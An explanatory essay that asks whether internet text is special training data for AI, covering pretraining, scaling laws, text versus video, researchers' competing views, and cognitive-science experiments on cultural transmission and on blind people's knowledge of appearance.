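# Internet text as pre-digested human thought: is text a special kind of training data for AI?

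## What a model is given when it trains on text, images or sensor readings

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more of it. People use these models to answer questions, write software and prove theorems, but programmers did not program those skills directly. Engineers started with a mathematical function containing billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and tuned them until the function predicted text well. Most of that text came from the internet.

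Researchers have used similar methods on other kinds of data, or modalities, such as images, video, speech and robot sensor readings. Models trained only on such data can do particular jobs very well, but they have not shown the breadth of text models. One proposed reason is that text is unusual training data, because a person has already noticed and sorted what it describes and thought it worth writing down. Other researchers doubt that text is special, or think that the success of text models hides a weakness. The dispute matters most for robotics and for science, where people have never written down much of what a machine would need to know.

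### Learning by prediction

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), engineers gather web pages, books and computer code, strip out menus and duplicates, and then train a model whose parameters start at random values. The model's only task at this stage is to predict pieces of the collection from the pieces before them.

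The pieces of text that a model is given are called tokens. A token can be a single character or a whole word, according to Google's *Understand and count tokens*, a guide for programmers. The full set of tokens that a model uses is its vocabulary. Common words usually stay whole, while rarer ones are split, so "highest" might become "high" and "est". OpenAI's rule of thumb for English is that a token is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word.

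Given a run of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary as the possible next one. Multiplying these probabilities along a passage gives the probability of the passage as a whole:

P(w₁, …, wₖ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₖ | w₁, …, wₖ₋₁)

Here w₁ to wₖ are the tokens in order, and the vertical bar means "given". A model that predicts single tokens well therefore gives "the cat sat" a much higher probability than "sat cat the".

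The loss measures how bad the model's predictions were. For each token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. Training software averages the loss over a batch of text, works out how a small change in each parameter would alter the average, and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. It then repeats this with the next batch. Researchers call the method self-supervised learning because the correct answers come from the document itself, so nobody has to label them.

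Predicting the next token is harder than it sounds because it can involve anything the documents cover. To reach a low loss on a page of worked sums, a model must get the digits right. Keeping track of the suspects helps it predict the last page of a detective story.

Pretraining is valuable because of transfer, which is improvement on a task or kind of data other than the one trained on. Van Duijn and colleagues note that pretraining a large commercial model can take months, whereas adapting it to a new task with a small set of examples typically takes minutes to hours, because the model reuses what it has already learned. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) expresses one form of transfer exactly, defining E with the subscript x|p as the lowest loss that a model could ever reach on dataset x after training only on dataset p. Much of the argument about text can be put as a question of which p gives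 good results on the widest range of x, though for many tasks, such as folding a shirt, the natural measure is a success rate and not a loss.

### How loss falls with size and data

Loss falls in a regular way as models and datasets grow, and researchers call a fitted formula for that fall a scaling law. The best-known version comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 language models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to the results:

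L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss at the end of pretraining, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens that the model trained on. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from having a finite model, and the third is the extra loss from a finite amount of training. The researchers estimate the constants A, B, α and β from measured losses.

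The original estimates contained errors. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) rebuilt most of the data from a published chart and obtained E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, with a wide margin of error on B. Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their law, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For a model of that size trained on that much data, the formula with the new estimates gives a loss of 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075, or about 1.97. A model would score the same if it always gave the correct next token a chance of about one in seven. At the floor, E, that chance would be about one in six. Doubling the data would shrink the last term from 0.075 to 0.058 and reduce the total loss by less than one percent.

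The same form of law also applies outside language. *Predict before you train* (2026) fits the equation to particle physics models that learn to sort jets, the sprays of particles from high-energy collisions, into 210 classes. There were too few data to locate the floor, though they showed that it lies below about 0.2. Even for text, *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the law's predictions get worse as the gap in computing power widens between the models used for the fit and the model whose loss is being predicted.

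A loss of 0.2 on particle jets and a loss of 1.97 on text do not show that the physics model learned more, because the lowest loss a model can reach depends on the data, the task and how engineers split the data into tokens. A scaling law also doesn't predict which abilities come with a lower loss, and the dispute about text is mostly about abilities.

### Prediction beyond text

*Multimodal Foundation Models*, a survey by Li, Gan and colleagues (2023), describes three kinds of signal that image models have learned from. Some models learn from pictures that people have labeled, with words such as "cup". Others learn from pictures paired with captions from the web. A third group learns from the pictures alone, for instance by filling in a part of the image that has been hidden. All three train on images, but the amount of human interpretation in the training data ranges from a sentence per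 picture to almost none. Anyone comparing text with images therefore has to specify which kind of image model they mean.

Video looks closer to text, since frames come in order and the next frame can serve as the answer. In *Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video*, Hwang, Shen and colleagues (2026) took a language model already trained on text and continued its training on video clips without captions. A separate vision network turned patches of each frame into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and the language model had to predict the next vector from those before it. Because these vectors have no finite vocabulary, the model could not give a probability to every candidate, as it does with text, so the loss measured the angle between the predicted vector and the real one.

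Other teams convert patches into a fixed set of codes to predict video the same way they would predict text, or they hide regions of a clip and train a model to reconstruct them. Sensor readings need similar decisions. A robot's joint angles and motor currents arrive as streams of numbers, and an engineer has to choose how finely to slice them before a model can start predicting.

### A cup falls off a table

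Suppose a camera films a cup falling off a table. Ten seconds of uncompressed high-definition video (1920 by 1080 pixels, three bytes per pixel, 30 frames per second) take up about 1.9 gigabytes. A witness writes, "The cup slid off the table because the table was tilted." That sentence takes up 56 bytes, about 33 million times less than the video.

The witness has done four separate things to get from one to the other.

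**Abstracting.** The video records colour values, not objects, and the values that belong to the cup change from frame to frame as it moves, turns and passes through shadow. The witness has separated the cup from the table, treated it as the same object throughout, and classed it with all other cups.

The sentence **compresses** the scene by leaving out the wallpaper, the grain of the wood and the light from the window. Machines come closer to matching this operation than any of the others. The factor of 33 million overstates the gap for a model in training, because most pixels repeat their neighbours or the previous frame, and engineers seldom feed a model raw pixels. Google counts 263 tokens per second of video for its Gemini models, or 2,630 for the ten-second video of the cup, against about 14 for the sentence. *VideoFlexTok* (2026), a method from Apple and the Swiss Federal Institute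 of Technology Lausanne, fits ten seconds of low-resolution video into 672 tokens, where a comparable standard method needs 5,376. Each token is one of 64,000 possible codes, so the whole clip takes up about 1.3 kilobytes. Some of the true detail is lost, and the software fills in plausible detail when it turns the codes back into video.

If a witness writes "The cup slid because the table was tilted", the word with the least support in a video of the event is "because". The frames show only a tilted table and then a sliding cup. To infer the cause, a learner with only video would need other clips for comparison, such as level tables on which cups stay put and tilted tables with a rubber mat. The witness drew on a lifetime of such comparisons and passed on the result in one word. The witness may also be wrong. Perhaps the table was wet, or someone out of view had pulled the cloth, and a reader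 who has only the sentence cannot check.

**Labelling.** The witness has named the event. "Slid off" distinguishes it from being pushed, dropped or knocked over, and groups it with other events that people have described in the same words. Labelling differs from abstracting. A cat may well treat all cups alike without having a name for them, and an archivist can name a clip "incident 14" without sorting its contents. The hand-labelled image collections described above name what is in a picture but usually don't explain how it came about.

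The sentence leaves out the cup's exact path and speed, whether it turned over, how steep the table was, the forces involved, and the sound when it hit the floor. The video lacks some of this too, since the byte count above includes no soundtrack and a camera flattens three dimensions into two. A force sensor in the tabletop that recorded six numbers a thousand times a second, at four bytes each, would add 240 kilobytes about how the cup pushed on the wood, which neither the sentence nor the video records. But nothing in those readings would identify the object as a cup.

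*On The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, an essay by Gyges on what different models have in common, describes text as "created, not recorded". There are exceptions to this contrast. Server logs and tables of temperatures are text in format but closer to recordings, and in video lectures and edited documentaries, someone has chosen, ordered and explained what the viewer sees. The four operations are common in text and rare in raw footage, but they do not define either one.

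### Similar training, unequal breadth

Text and video are both abundant online and both suit training by prediction, but in *Video as the New Language for Real-World Decision Making*, Yang, Walker and colleagues (2024) observed that language models had changed much real-world work while video generation had mostly stayed within entertainment. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, had spent at least ten years on prediction from video, hoping that a model would pick up how the world works by learning what happens next. In a conversation published as *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he said he was surprised that such a simple form of prediction worked so well for text, and that video had proved much harder. Two models trained on 1.4 trillion tokens each allow a rough comparison. Chinchilla, trained on text, correctly answered 67.5% of the questions in a broad multiple-choice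 exam, with subjects from law to physics. The model described in *World Modeling with Probabilistic Structure Integration* (2025), trained on internet video, is used to predict video, track motion, estimate depth and outline objects. The match in token counts is partly a coincidence, since video tokens and text tokens are different things, and a model without words can't take a written exam. Language models also go through later stages of training that add to their skills. Even with these caveats, it is puzzling that similar training methods gave much broader abilities from text than from video.

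There are three competing views on whether text is a special kind of training data. On the digestion view, text is unusually easy to learn from because human minds have already processed the world in it. On the parity view, text is one kind of data among several and has no special status once scale, format and training method are equal. On the grounding view, text captures only a small part of the information in the world, and a machine can acquire general intelligence only by learning from perception and action.

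## The case that text records the results of human thinking

People who hold the digestion view explain the gap between text and video by pointing out that people compose text, while cameras record whatever is in front of them. Sergey Levine based an account of language models on this difference in *Language Models in Plato's Cave* (2025). Levine is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, which develops general-purpose models to control robots.

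### A copy made from shadows

In Plato's allegory, prisoners in a cave see only shadows on a wall and must infer the rest of the world from them. In Levine's version, the internet is the wall and human minds cast the shadows.

Levine starts with an argument that language models learn as people do. Scientists tend to trust a theory that is simple and predicts a great deal, such as Hooke's law for springs. Next-token prediction is also simple, and it produces systems that do much of what a mind does, so perhaps brains learn in a similar way. He then offers a different explanation, that a system could come to resemble a mind by observing minds at work and copying them, rather than by learning about the world as a mind does. He calls training on text "an incredibly indirect process for scanning human brains", and the result a "crude copy".

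His evidence is that video models have not matched language models. If predicting what comes next were how the brain learns, it should work well on video, since children learn by looking for years before they can read. Copying would explain the gap. A language model only has to learn how people use ideas such as "cup" and "because", while a video model has to come up with them.

This inference rests on a single comparison, and video models could lag for other reasons, such as the amount of detail in every frame. Levine's contrast also assumes that brains learn in some other way, which nobody has established. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) argues that a brain is also a predictor, guessing its next sensation instead of its next word. If so, brains and language models apply the same method to different data. Levine's point about the data would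 still hold, but it would be odd that a child learns so much more with this method from sight and hearing than a machine does from video, unless the child starts with something the machine lacks.

### What pretraining supplies

Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, thinks AI systems lack what evolution gives animals. A newborn zebra runs after its mother within minutes, he told Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), so evolution must have built that skill in. Engineers don't know how to rerun evolution, so they train networks to imitate what people have put on the internet. Karpathy calls the resulting systems "ghosts" to distinguish them from animals. He calls pretraining "crappy evolution", a practical way to reach a starting point from which a system can learn more. In his post *Animals vs Ghosts*, from the same month, he added that training billions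 of parameters requires a signal rich in information, which engineers can get from the huge number of documents on the internet.

Karpathy's career provides a rough test of this. At OpenAI he worked on an agent meant to learn to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse through trial and reward. It pressed keys more or less at random and hardly ever earned a reward, so it had almost nothing to learn from. By 2025 developers were building such agents on top of language models, and these worked much better. Computing power and training methods had also improved, so text doesn't account for all of the difference. The comparison still shows why the starting point matters, because an agent can improve through reward only if it sometimes succeeds.

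Patel objected that pretraining seems to give a model a stock of facts, while evolution must pass on a way of learning. The human genome holds about three gigabytes, far too little to specify every connection in a brain. Karpathy replied that a model picks up both facts and routines for handling patterns, including the ability to learn from examples a user gives it. He suspects that the facts hold models back, and he would like to remove many of them and keep a "cognitive core" of problem-solving routines. For Karpathy, then, the most valuable thing in a document may be how its author thought, even where its facts are useless.

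In the same conversation, Patel estimated that the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens, has room for about 0.07 bits per token. That is too little to store most of the text word for word, so whatever the model copied from people must consist largely of regularities that recur across many documents.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, described pretraining data to Patel in *Ilya Sutskever — We're moving from the age of scaling* (2025) as "the whole world as projected by people onto text". He named two strengths: there is a huge amount of it, and nobody has to think hard about what to include. The second matters because engineers have to choose the tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and Sutskever suspects that they drift towards tasks that resemble the published tests. People writing on the internet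 had already chosen what to write about, mostly without such tests in mind.

Sutskever does not think human learning has a counterpart to pretraining. He said that a fifteen-year-old has taken in a tiny fraction of the data and knows much less than a model, but knows it more deeply and avoids some mistakes that models make. We would expect this if Levine is right, because a copy of finished thoughts could cover a great deal and still lack whatever produced them. Another possible reason is that evolution gives people a better start, as Karpathy thinks. Sutskever was speaking about the models of November 2025.

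### Observation turned into behaviour

In *Foom & Doom 2*, an essay on the risks of future AI, Steven Byrnes (2025) argues that language models learn to imitate in a way that brains do not. When the next letter in a pretraining document is "a", training makes the model more likely to output "a" in that context. Byrnes calls this "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior". When a person watches someone else, the brain predicts sights and sounds, but those predictions are not commands to its own muscles. People imitate each other because they want to. Someone may try skateboarding after seeing an admired friend take it up, but may be put off if a despised acquaintance does the same.

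His point helps to explain why text and video differ. A video of a person folding a shirt does not contain the signals that moved the hands, so a model that learns to predict the next frame can draw frames but still can't fold a shirt. In writing, the act and the record of it are the same string of characters, so a model that can predict the string can also perform the act. This has little to do with how much thought went into the text, and would hold even for a careless or dull writer or a bare list of chess moves.

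Byrnes claims that when a current language model does something skilful, "99%" of the explanation is that a human would have written the same in similar circumstances. He supports this with an example he admits is half-invented. Suppose a model with random parameters has a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ of writing a certain difficult proof. The probability rises to 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after training on human and AI feedback, and 30% after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. If each doubling of the probability counts as one bit, pretraining contributes about 156 bits and everything later about 8. Pretraining's share is therefore 95% on his own numbers, which is close enough to his claim.

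But this measure overstates pretraining's importance. Random tokens almost never form a sentence, so a large part of the 156 bits reflects the ability to produce grammatical English and ordinary mathematical notation. The last 8 bits are the difference between finding the proof once in a thousand attempts and finding it three times in ten, which would matter a great deal to a mathematician. Byrnes warns that the 99% figure might stop being true if reinforcement learning grows enough. Five months later Sutskever, repeating what he had read on Twitter, said that companies seemed to be using more computing power for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. He added that the model learns relatively little from each attempt, which is close to Byrnes's reason for giving reinforcement learning a small share.

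Byrnes and Karpathy agree about language models but disagree about how people learn. Byrnes traces all competent human behaviour to reinforcement learning in the brain, while Karpathy doubts that people use much reinforcement learning for problem-solving. Levine's claim that language models lack the human learning process therefore has wide support among people who hold the digestion view, but they don't agree on what that process is.

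### Density, exposure and selection

Writers who call text special often conflate three claims: that text is dense in useful information, that it exposes the steps and concepts of human thought, and that it covers what its writers cared about enough to write down. Each could be true even if the others were false.

Gyges argues that text is valuable training data because it is dense. People write to communicate, so text contains little that is useless, unlike the repetitive pixels of a picture. If density is what counts, a model should learn more per token from text than from video, and the gap should narrow as engineers get better at removing the repetition from video. Dense data also need not record anyone's thinking. A computer can print a year of tide times for a harbour on a few pages, and every figure will be useful to a sailor, though the table contains no reasoning. On the density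 account, training on such records should produce models about as capable as those trained on prose.

If the exposure claim is right, a model should learn to solve problems better from documents that include the derivations, objections and corrections behind their conclusions than from documents that state only the same conclusions. Exposure doesn't require density, since a ten-minute recording of someone talking through a long division reveals a lot about the method but gives only one number. Many texts also don't show the thinking that produced them. A published proof usually leaves out the failed attempts, and a train timetable shows none of the planning behind it.

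Selection is subtler. Gyges points out that the strings on the web are a minute share of all possible strings, and that people filtered them by deciding what to write, so they are at least somewhat about things people discuss. A model that benefits from this filter should be strong on subjects people write about at length and weaker on whatever they find too obvious to mention or too hard to put into words, for which Gyges gives the example of the feel of an egg. This weakness may be smaller than it sounds. In a related test, researchers asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. It gave a coherent answer, evidently because enough people had written about eggs in other contexts.

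A family making a home video selects what to record, such as the birthday cake rather than the carpet, without condensing or explaining it. Selection also affects how people measure AI's success. The people who write exams for AI care about much the same things as the people who wrote the web, so a model trained on text starts out closer to what those exams test. Some of the model's apparent breadth could come from that match.

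The density claim is the easiest of these to defend, but it supports the digestion view the least. Someone who holds the parity view can accept that a token of text contains more than a token of video and conclude that video needs better compression. The exposure claim would make text different in kind, because no compression method can recover a line of reasoning from footage in which nobody expressed one. It also needs the most evidence, and the best evidence for it concerns models that write out their reasoning before they answer.

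### Facts that no mind produced

Plenty of text reports things that nobody thought up. When a chemist measures a melting point, the number she writes down depends on the substance, not on her opinions. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, used cases like this to argue against the idea that a model trained on human text can become no cleverer than the humans who wrote it.

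Yudkowsky's clearest example is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers and then the two primes. The writer picks 89 and 97, multiplies them and writes "8,633, 89, 97". A model that reads from left to right has to factor 8,633 to predict the rest of the line, which is much harder than multiplying. With primes hundreds of digits long, the writer can still multiply them easily, but the model has no practical way to factor the product. Yudkowsky finds the same imbalance in ordinary documents. To predict the results section of a scientific paper, a model would need to know how the experiment came out. A writer can make a mistake without trying, but to predict it, a model would need to know which mistake that writer tends to make. A model also gets only a brief computation for each token of a passage that someone may have polished for days.

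Yudkowsky quotes Sutskever for the general principle that a model learning to predict text learns to predict "the causal processes of which the text is a shadow". Levine uses the same image, but for him the human mind casts the shadow, while for Yudkowsky everything that affects what people write does, including the melting point. *The Cave Allegory Revisited* places the language model in a deeper cave, where it can't see the shadows and only hears the prisoners talk about them. It still learns about the outside world, because that knowledge helps it predict the conversation. The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* describes a similar emerging theory, in which next-token prediction leads a language model to build its own model of the world.

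The best reply to Yudkowsky's essay came from a commenter who argued that what a loss function rewards tells you very little about what a limited system will learn. A language model that reads a million lists of large primes will not learn to factor them by prediction, so the loss on those tokens stays high, and training finds easier improvements elsewhere. For example, the model can predict a results section fairly well from the hypothesis the researchers favoured in their introduction and the effect sizes usual in their field. These are regularities in how scientists think and write, and a system that copies human minds would learn them first.

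The same commenter observed that predicting the signals from a human retina is, in the limit, just as demanding as predicting the internet. This weakens Yudkowsky's argument as an explanation of why text has worked so well. Video is full of processes that are hard to predict, so if hard prediction problems were enough to produce general ability, video models should have acquired it too. Unlike the argument from difficulty, Levine's account offers an explanation of why they did not.

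Yudkowsky replied in the thread that he had been answering people who thought imitation puts a ceiling on ability, and had never meant to rank the two tasks in the abstract. He is right about the ceiling, because a model can still lower its loss by improving after it has matched the writer. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026) makes the same case. The two positions are reasonably compatible. A model could take over human concepts early in training, because they are the easiest way to lower the loss, and then use them to work out things that the writers did not know. Holders of the digestion view can accept this if they give up the idea that a copy must be worse than the original at everything. One later reviewer of Yudkowsky's essay added that the limits of a pure text predictor had little practical importance by 2024, since developers were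 already adding synthetic data and other kinds of training.

### Observations that would count against the view

The digestion view easily becomes unfalsifiable if we credit every success to what people wrote and blame every failure on what they left out. Some possible findings would still be hard to explain away.

The clearest evidence against this case would be a model that became broadly capable from video alone, without captions, speech or a language model to start from. Researchers could test it with visual puzzles and planning tasks instead of written questions. LeCun chose to work on video because he believed that "if we can do video, we can do everything", and Yang and colleagues note that video captures facts about the physical world that are hard to put into words. Such a model would remove Levine's main piece of evidence. Because people choose what to film and upload, researchers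 would have to use something like footage from fixed security cameras to rule out the effect of human selection as well.

A second kind of evidence would come from text without thought behind it. If a program generated strings of symbols by rules unrelated to human concepts, and training on them gave a model the same range of abilities as training on books, the advantage of text would lie in its format. A narrower result would be enough to refute the exposure claim. It would fail if models trained only on conclusions reasoned as well as models also trained on the working behind them.

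Karpathy's version, which treats text as a necessary starting point, would be wrong if an agent with no pretraining on human documents learned office work through reward alone at a reasonable cost. Robots that learned household tasks just as readily without any language would also be evidence against the view, although Levine told Patel in *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think* (2025) that spoken instructions help his company's robots improve.

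New discoveries by language models are weaker evidence against the digestion view than they seem. A model that proves a new theorem has gone beyond what any writer knew, but it may have done so by combining methods that people had written down, or through later training on answers that a computer could check. A proof that depended on concepts not derived from anything in human writing would be stronger evidence against the view.

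## Language as the carrier of accumulated human culture

Levine, Karpathy and others who hold the digestion view reason mostly from how AI models behave. Cognitive scientists reached a related idea by asking why people know so much more than any one of them could find out alone. Much of their answer is that each generation inherits what earlier ones learned, with language as one of the main ways of passing it on. If so, a model trained on text has access to the same inherited knowledge. Their experiments also give some idea of what people fail to convey in words.

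### The ratchet

Cumulative culture is knowledge and skill that grow as each generation adds to what it learned from the last. The psychologist Michael Tomasello compared it to a ratchet, a toothed wheel that turns forwards but can't slip back. In his account, many animals invent things, but they rarely copy an invention faithfully enough to keep it until one of them improves it. Caldwell and Millen (2008), in *Studying cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, define the term with the same image. They had also produced the effect in groups of four people who built towers from spaghetti and modelling clay, and the towers got taller as newcomers replaced old members.

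The anthropologist Joseph Henrich added that the ratchet depends on how many people can learn from one another. He calls a well-connected population a "collective brain" and argues that small, isolated groups can lose skills their ancestors had. The review *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes a laboratory test of this idea by Muthukrishna and colleagues. Chains of people learned difficult tasks such as tying complex knots, and those who could observe five predecessors made much more progress over the generations than those who could observe only one.

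One of Henrich's examples is bitter cassava, a root that releases cyanide. Some Amazonian peoples scrape, grate and wash it, then leave the pulp for two days before baking it. Boiling alone removes the bitterness and prevents immediate sickness, so a cook who shortened the procedure might notice nothing wrong for years. Nobody had to understand the chemistry for the full routine to spread, because people copied what successful households did. The routine improved over generations.

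This complicates Levine's view of text as a record of people's thinking. A written cassava recipe would hold knowledge that is very hard to rediscover, but it would reveal no reasoning, because nobody had reasoned it out. Cumulative culture is therefore better evidence that text is dense in useful information than that it exposes human thought.

### Teaching people to make stone tools

Culture needs accurate copying to accumulate, and Morgan, Uomini and colleagues (2015), in *Experimental evidence for the co-evolution of hominin tool-making teaching and language*, measured how much teaching and speech improve that copying. They asked 184 people to make sharp flakes by striking flint with a hammerstone, as human ancestors did 2.5 million years ago. A trained experimenter acted as tutor to the first person in each chain, who then acted as tutor to the second, and so on for up to ten people.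 Each learner had five minutes with the tutor and then tried to make as many good flakes as possible from one piece of flint.

The researchers compared five ways of learning. The first group of learners saw only the flakes their tutor had made, and the second watched the tutor at work. In the third group, tutors could also slow down, turn to give a better view and adjust the learner's grip. In the fourth, they could also gesture, and in the fifth, they could also speak. The table gives the estimates for the first learner in a chain.

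| How people learned | Usable flakes | Share of flakes that were usable | Chance that a blow made a usable flake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examining finished flakes | 15.8 | 55% | 3% |
| Watching the tutor | 18.3 | 58% | 4% |
| Adding slow demonstration and help with grip | 19.6 | 72% | 6% |
| Adding gestures | 21.7 | 72% | 7% |
| Adding speech | 25.2 | 73% | 10% |

Watching alone brought no clear benefit on any of the study's six measures. Learners whose tutors could speak made the most flakes and wasted the fewest blows. But nearly all the improvement in the share of usable flakes came with slow demonstration and help with grip, and speech added almost nothing.

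Morgan and colleagues suspect that speech helped because it supplied names. A blow is over so quickly that a learner watching it can't tell which features matter. The term "platform angle" identifies one of them, the angle of the flint at the edge where the hammer lands, and gives the learner a way to pass it on. This is the same kind of labelling as describing a falling cup with the words "slid off", but applied to a skill. The explanation is only a suggestion, because the researchers did not compare lessons that used such terms with lessons that avoided them.

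The advantage had disappeared by the fifth person in a chain, when performance was similar however people had learned. Correct advice about the platform angle was lost quickly, while advice about the edge survived longer. Morgan and colleagues blame the five-minute lessons, and expect that the benefits of teaching would have lasted longer if learners had had more time and could practice between lessons. Their chains lost knowledge and never built on it, so the experiment shows that speech improves copying, but not that it lets knowledge accumulate. Writing would have stopped the advice itself from degrading, though each reader would still have had to turn it into a skill.

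A more serious problem with applying the result to text is that the tutors who spoke could also demonstrate and point. *Speech, stone tool-making and the evolution of language* (Cataldo, Migliano and Vinicius, 2018) tested speech without gesture, and those learners made worse tools than people who learned from gesture alone or from both together. Words were useful for teaching this skill when added to a demonstration, but they were a poor substitute for one.

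### Languages that become easier to learn

People pass on language itself as well as the knowledge it carries. In *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008) tested what happens to a language as it passes from one learner to the next, a process called iterated learning. They told volunteers they would be learning an alien language, which had a written word for each of 27 pictures. Each picture showed a black, blue or red square, circle or triangle, with an arrow to show whether it moved horizontally, bounced or spiralled.

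The first volunteer in each chain studied words that a computer had randomly assigned to pictures. The volunteer saw 14 of the 27 pictures with their words and then had to give the words for all 27. These answers, including the guesses for unseen pictures, became the language for the next person, and so on through ten people. None of them realized that they were part of a chain, and many didn't notice that the test included new pictures.

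The researchers measured copying errors by counting the letters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn each answer into the previous person's word. They scaled the count so that 0 meant identical words and 1 meant completely different ones. Across four chains, the average error fell by 0.75 between the first generation and the last. Near the end of some chains, volunteers reproduced the entire language perfectly after seeing about half of it.

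They could do this because the languages had shrunk from 27 words to between two and five. In one chain, everything that moved horizontally became "tuge" and everything that spiralled became "poi", while the words for bouncing objects depended on shape. Such a language was easy to learn but not very informative. All four languages eventually stopped distinguishing colours, and one volunteer concluded that colour wasn't important to the aliens.

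In a second experiment, with 40 more people, the researchers blocked this shortcut. Whenever a word stood for several pictures, the computer kept only one of them in the next person's lessons. The average error still fell, by 0.43, and the final languages had between 12 and 23 words. In one chain, all but one of the words came to have three parts, for colour, shape and movement. A learner then needs to know nine parts instead of 27 words. Fourteen pictures chosen at random will almost certainly include every colour, shape and movement, so a learner can work out the whole language from about half of it.

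No volunteer was trying to improve anything. The languages changed because a learner who happens not to see a word can rebuild it only if it follows a pattern, so words that fit no pattern are lost. Real languages have passed through far more learners, and children also have to master them from a limited sample. On its page about this research, *The “alien language” experiment*, the University of Edinburgh group proposes that "language has adapted to be good at being learned by us", in contrast to the common view that human brains evolved to be good at learning language. Some of this may not require communication. In Cornish, Dale and colleagues' *Sequence Memory Constraints Give Rise to Language-Like Structure through Iterated Learning* (2017), people only tried to recall sequences, and the sequences gained language-like patterns as they passed from person to person.

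This helps the digestion view explain why text is learnable regardless of how hard the writer was thinking. Even a careless sentence uses words and grammar that have survived many generations of learners, a history that raw video lacks.

But the learners in that history were human. A language model has a far larger memory, so different things may be easy for it to learn. The experiments were also small, with eight chains of university students who already spoke at least one language and might have imposed its habits. Kirby and colleagues reply that those habits can't explain everything, because the two experiments produced different kinds of structure. In the first experiment, the languages also lost information as they became easier to learn, so someone who studied only the final languages would never discover that the pictures had colours.

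### What people blind from birth know about appearance

The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke thought that a blind person could learn to call marigolds yellow while believing that yellow was a texture. People who have never seen provide a real test of how much someone can learn about the visible world through words.

Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, gave 20 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people cards naming 30 animals. Participants sorted the cards into piles by shape, then by skin texture and by colour. The researchers compared how often each group put the same two animals together. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the correlation between the groups was 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture, but only 0.35 for colour.

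That order is surprising, because colour was the easiest of the three to describe. Sighted participants named their colour piles in a word or two and mostly chose the same words, whereas their descriptions of shape were long and varied. If blind people had learned mainly by memorizing descriptions, they should have done best on colour.

Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people work out an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a crow is a bird can infer that it has wings and feathers, but not that it is black. Blind participants' mistakes fit this explanation. Half thought that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. When asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich had the most different shape, 63% of blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird, while 65% of sighted participants chose the parrot.

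The conclusion assumed that sighted people mention the colours they find easy to name. Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, checked this in 750 million words of film and television subtitles. When speakers mentioned the colour of one of the 30 animals, they named its typical colour only 25% of the time. For 23 of the animals, the colour mentioned most often was an unusual one, as in "white elephant". People rarely state what their listeners already know. Blind participants might therefore have been learning from descriptions all along, but the descriptions were a poor guide to typical colours. The objection is convincing for colour, and it measures the selection effect that Gyges described.

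Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan (2019), in *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge*, doubted that inference was necessary for learning appearance from language. They used a simple program that learns about words only by predicting which other words appear near them. Its measures of how alike animals were correlated with the judgments of both blind and sighted people, and it recovered much of the grouping into birds, fish and mammals. Kim and colleagues replied in *Inference is key to learning appearance from language* (2019) that blind and sighted people agreed with each other more than either group did with the program, which also made errors no person makes, such as assigning feathers to goldfish. They accepted that language is a key source of knowledge about appearance, but still disagreed with Lewis and colleagues about how people extract it.

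Later work has strengthened the case for inference. The National Eye Institute (2021) reported on another Johns Hopkins study, which found that people born blind understand why two bananas are likely to be the same colour. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours various objects were likely to have. Both groups expected more colours on a fairy tale book than on an instruction manual. Blind people's estimates had a correlation of 0.82 with separate ratings of how much colour helps each object do its job, compared with 0.84 for sighted people. One blind participant explained that fairy tale books are for children and that colours grab a child's attention.

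Blind people also learn through touch, so their results for shape and texture probably overstate what words alone can teach. Colour is a cleaner test because it can't be felt, and blind people learned general principles about colour better than particular facts. A language model is trained on far more language than anyone hears, including encyclopedias that state obvious facts, and a text-only version of GPT-4 could give the colour of an aardvark.

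### Large models as cultural technologies

In 2025 the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the political scientist Henry Farrell, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans applied this way of thinking to AI in the journal *Science*. They argued that people should regard large models as cultural and social technologies instead of as intelligent agents in the making. Farrell expanded on this in a post, *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?* An earlier paper by Gopnik and two colleagues had compared the models to writing, print, libraries and internet search, which all changed how people access what others know. "Social" refers to systems such as markets and bureaucracies, which turn something too complicated for anyone to grasp into a usable but less detailed summary.

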